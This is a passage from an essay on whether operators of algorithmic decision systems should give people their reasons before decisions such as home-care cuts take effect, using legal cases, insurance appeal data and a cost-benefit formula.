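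Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base their argument on consent. A company that asks for someone's data often can't predict everything its algorithm will do with it, so the company is asking her to trust that it will answer for the results. Kim and Routledge argue that this gives her two rights to later explanations. If the company harms or wrongs her, it owes her an account of what happened, which is also part of any sincere apology. Even if it hasn't harmed her, she can ask how it has used her data, so that she can decide whether to keep trusting it.

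Other accounts also give explanations a purpose beyond correction. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opaque, life-changing decisions can prevent people from shaping their lives according to their own goals.

These accounts give good reasons for explaining a decision even after the harm is done, but not for waiting until then. If Finch gets the agency's reasons on 1 March, she can still use them in June to understand what happened or to campaign for a better formula. A later explanation adds something only when it covers facts that nobody knew earlier, such as how the agency dealt with her reply.

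Karlan and Kugelberg raise a more radical objection in *No right to an explanation* (2025), arguing that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, including one of a specific bureaucratic decision. But the case for explaining first doesn't require a general right, only that, for some irreversible decisions, reasons help enough people to correct mistakes. Vredenburgh herself warns that an explanation cannot overturn a refusal of benefits without an appeals process.

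### When a later correction still helps

Irreversibility comes in degrees, so later correction can still help. A patient who falls after losing her aide still benefits if the agency sends the aide back.

Courts also call some harms irreparable mainly because they are hard to value in money. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a manufacturer of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, leaving the distributor with at least $10 million of unsold stock. Judge Richard Posner thought the difficulty of measuring a loss was a fairly mild problem, because a court is as likely to award too much as too little. He was more worried that the manufacturer was insolvent and might never pay.

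His reasoning applies better to a company's lost sales than to a broken hip, because damages can't undo the injury. But it shows that a useful rule should depend on how much of the loss a later correction would repair, instead of sorting effects into reversible and irreversible ones.

### Giving reasons early enough

Kim and Routledge defend only later explanations of specific decisions, partly because they accept Wachter and colleagues' claim that nobody can know the reasons for a decision before it is made. That is a good objection to earlier explanation when the output takes effect at once, but not in a case like Finch's, where it takes effect weeks later.

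A harder problem is that the operator may be unable to give reasons that are both accurate and usable. Most people can't follow a full account of a complex model, and a simple one may misdescribe it. Vredenburgh proposes that operators give a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, and that people get free expert help in using it. Where the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or distributes something people are entitled to, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to comply.

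A high-level description can be enough when the rule itself is faulty. She notes that after campaigners publicised how Australia's Robodebt software averaged incomes, people could correct their debts without a detailed account of their own cases. But a description of the home-care formula would not include what the nurse wrote about Finch.

### Whether people respond in time

Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants who had the same evidence but whose father was not a lawyer would have done nothing.

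People often do not respond even when a decision concerns their health. Medicare Advantage patients rarely appeal when an insurer refuses to approve care in advance, although most appeals succeed (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026).

Appeals are much rarer after the patient has had the treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) examined private insurance bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from providers in their networks. Patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of these refusals, and insurers upheld 66 per cent of the refusals they reconsidered.

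About nine in 100 refusals before care ended in at least a partial reversal, compared with roughly one in 1,000 after it. Timing may not explain this gap, because the two groups differ in other ways. Medicare patients are mostly older, and many refusals after care concern duplicate claims or missing paperwork. The gap is much smaller within HealthCare.gov-type insurance. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* (2026) reports that those insurers reversed 43 per cent of appealed refusals before care in 2025, compared with about 34 per cent of those after care in 2024.

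Operators are also partly responsible for low response rates. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate". A state senator complained that they no longer had a caseworker to ask which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh's free experts would restore that help. They would also see many cases, so they could notice patterns that no single applicant could.

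### What delay costs

Delay can harm the people it is meant to protect. An American patient who needs her insurer's approval already has to wait. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) explains that in 2025 most insurers had 14 or 15 days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. If insurers also had to observe a hold period before refusing her, she would go without treatment for longer. The argument for a hold therefore applies mainly to decisions that take away something a person already has.

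Even then, the operator has to pay for what the person keeps in the meantime. Finch's care costs about $100 a day, so a 14-day hold costs $1,400 if her score is right.

However, the agency could give her much of the time she needs, without paying for an extra visit, by sending her the nurse's answers and the score as soon as it has them. An operator should count only the delay it adds in order to hear from people, plus any harm from people who use the extra time to cheat.

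### A simple comparison

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, and *K* the average loss from delaying one decision. Let *b* be the share of errors that people catch if they get the reasons before a decision takes effect, and *a* the share they catch if they get the reasons afterwards. Let *r* be the share of *L* that a later correction repairs.

If the operator explains afterwards, the expected loss per decision is *pL*(1 − *ar*), because people catch a share *a* of the errors and recover a share *r* of each loss. If it explains first, the expected loss is *pL*(1 − *b*), and the hold adds *K*. Explaining first is therefore better when

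*pL*(*b* − *ar*) > *K*

Suppose that 5 per cent of an agency's decisions are wrong, each error costs the person $20,000, people catch 30 per cent of errors whenever they get the reasons, and a hold costs $100. (All these figures are invented.)

| Share of the loss that a later correction repairs | Benefit of explaining first | Cost of the hold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $30 | $100 | Explain afterwards |
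| Two-thirds | $100 | $100 | Either |
| None | $300 | $100 | Explain first |

For the same error rate and loss, explaining a decision before it takes effect or afterward can be justified, depending on how much a later correction can repair. This comparison uses much the same factors as *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The benefit of delaying the decision is a form of option value.

The result depends heavily on how many people respond. If they catch only 5 per cent of errors at either time, explaining first is worth $50 per decision even when no loss is repairable, which is less than the $100 cost of the hold. The hold could still be worthwhile if the agency got more people to respond. If a $20 phone call to each person raised the share of errors caught to 30 per cent, the agency would spend $120 per decision and prevent $300 of harm.

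People may also respond less to a warning than to the loss itself, because a letter about next month's care is easier to ignore than an aide who doesn't come. If people catch 10 per cent of errors beforehand but would catch 40 per cent afterwards, and a later correction repairs half the loss, explaining first leaves them $100 worse off on average, even if the hold is free.

That result depends on treating the two approaches as alternatives. An agency that explains first can still hear appeals later, and some people who missed the letter will appeal. In the first row of the table, if those people caught 30 per cent of the remaining errors, the benefit of adding a hold would rise from $30 to $219, easily enough to justify the hold. If everyone who ignored the letter also failed to appeal, the benefit would stay at $30. The actual benefit is probably somewhere in between, but no experiment has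 measured it.

Short holds also look better on these figures. Fourteen days of Finch's care would cost far more than the $300 benefit. If one score in four were wrong instead of one in 20, the benefit would be $1,500, which would cover the care. An agency that doesn't know its error rate can't tell whether a hold that long is worth the cost.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives no value to explaining correct decisions, which make up 95 per cent of the total in this example. But someone who rightly loses her care may still feel that the agency owed her its reasons before it acted. Dignity doesn't always require a conversation with an official. Aziz Huq suggests in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people on welfare, who often face stigma, might find dealing with software less humiliating than dealing with a person.

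Using averages can also obscure who benefits. Suppose half the patients have a relative who can help them, catch 50 per cent of errors and would lose $10,000 from each one. The other half live alone, catch 10 per cent and would lose $30,000. The averages are still 30 per cent and $20,000. But if no loss is repairable, explaining first is worth only $200 per decision instead of $300. The patients with helpful relatives get more than 60 per cent of that benefit, although they have less to lose. The agency could do more good by using its budget to visit patients who live alone than by giving everyone a longer hold.

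A hold can harm other people too. If another patient is waiting for Finch's aide and loses $150 worth of care during the hold, the cost of the hold rises to $250. Explaining first is then better only if a later correction would repair less than a sixth of Finch's loss. If the decision is about a ventilator or a donated liver, the harm to the other patient could outweigh everything else.

When errors share a cause, one successful challenge can protect everyone affected. Suppose a single fault in the formula would wrongly end care for 50 patients on the same day, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of proving it. There is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of them will, and if the agency then rechecks everyone, all 50 keep their care. Delaying decisions so that people can challenge them can therefore be very valuable even when few people respond, as long as the agency has to look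 for others with the same problem.

### Interim orders

A judge who considers freezing a situation until trial makes a similar comparison. Posner put it into a formula: grant the order if

*P* × *H<sub>p</sub>* > (1 − *P*) × *H<sub>d</sub>*

Here *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H<sub>p</sub>* is the irreparable harm to her if the judge refuses the order, and *H<sub>d</sub>* is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The judge can count harm to third parties on either side.

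The disclosure formula reduces to this one if people catch every error at either time. The benefit of explaining first is then *pL*(1 − *r*), the chance of an error multiplied by the irreparable part of the loss. With the agency's figures and no possible repair, that comes to $1,000, over three times the benefit when people catch only 30 per cent of errors. A judge can leave out the response rate because the plaintiff is already in court, but an agency that writes to 1,000 people can't assume they will all reply.

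Posner admitted that judges usually can't put numbers on these factors, and other judges were wary of the formula. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, a concurring judge called it "intellectually diverting" and relied on the traditional standards instead. An operator's estimates of *b* and *L* will often be just as rough, so the disclosure formula is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for settling close cases.

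English judges reach much the same conclusion without algebra. Lord Hoffmann, in *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd* (2009), wrote that a court should choose the course likely to cause "the least irremediable prejudice". The bank had given an investment company 32 days' notice that it would close the company's accounts, and later extended the deadline. Three days before the new deadline, the company applied to a judge without telling the bank and persuaded the judge to block the closure.

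Hoffmann thought judges should hear applications made without notice only if notice would let the other side defeat the order, or if there is literally no time to give it. Even then a phone call is often possible, and "any notice is better than none." The same test would suit automated decisions. A platform may have to suspend a driver within the hour, but it can usually phone him first.

### Paying for mistakes afterwards

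The formula treats the error rate as fixed, but an operator that has to pay for its mistakes has an incentive to make fewer. Later explanations can strengthen that incentive by showing people when they have a claim. They might therefore prevent future harm to others even if they come too late for the person who receives them.

Steven Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows when this incentive is strong enough. A company spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability *π*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society would want it to minimise *x* + *π*(*x*)*h*. A company that faces only lawsuits minimises

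*x* + *π*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the most the company can pay. If an error costs $20,000 but only one victim in 20 sues, the company will treat each error as if it cost $1,000. It would not spend $2,000 to prevent one.

A regulator can avoid this by requiring a fixed level of care, but in the model it doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it has to set one standard based on the average. That standard is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Regulation therefore works better when victims rarely sue, companies can't pay, or companies could do similar amounts of harm. If every victim sues and every company can pay in full, liability alone is best. Between these extremes, using both is usually best for society, and the standard can be lower than it would be without lawsuits. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation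 of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) adds administrative costs to the comparison.

A compulsory hold period resembles a regulatory standard, and explaining and compensating afterwards is closer to liability. On this view, a short hold for everyone, with compensation for the remaining errors, will often be better than a long hold or compensation alone. The case for a hold is especially strong when the decision-maker is a state agency that courts can't order to repay past benefits.

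The comparison is imperfect because Shavell's companies know how much harm they could do, whereas a delivery platform can't judge this without knowing things like which drivers have rent due on Friday.

### Other ways to prevent the harm

Disclosure works only if the affected person notices the error and replies. An employee who reviews each decision before it takes effect can catch some errors without a reply, even when the person never opens the letter. If the review costs $60 and catches 30 per cent of errors, it prevents as much irreparable harm as the $100 hold for less money.

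But the two methods catch different errors. A reviewer might notice that the formula has ignored a diagnosis in Finch's file, but she won't discover that the nurse ticked the wrong box unless she calls Finch. She may also trust the software too much. In 2020, Huq found no strong evidence of this problem with machine learning, and suggested frequent audits to guard against it. The 2023 experiment in which clinicians followed a biased X-ray model has since provided some evidence of it.

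A ban on automated decisions goes further, but its value depends on how well people would decide instead. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city gave up the tool in 2018 under pressure from residents, and its hit rate fell sharply. In the home-care example, if officials were wrong 8 per cent of the time and the software 5 per cent, a ban would add $600 of expected harm to each decision before any corrections.

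Huq would still keep machines out of decisions where there is too little data, where nobody can measure what the machine is supposed to predict, or where a moral judgment is required. Explaining such a decision early would not make a machine suitable for it.

For other government decisions, he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. He prefers this to a right to a human decision partly because individuals may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard".

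The low appeal rates support him. If better software reduced the agency's error rate from 5 to 4 per cent, it would prevent $200 of harm per decision without relying on people to read a letter. A lower error rate would also weaken the case for waiting. At 1 per cent, explaining first would be worth only $60 per decision even if no loss were repairable, which is less than the $100 cost of the hold.

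Better software can't remove every error, however, and an industry's common standards may be poor. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one person made the effort to investigate the result. A system that is right about almost everyone can still attach one person's record to another. Taylor would have been more likely to catch the error herself if she had seen the report before the refusal.
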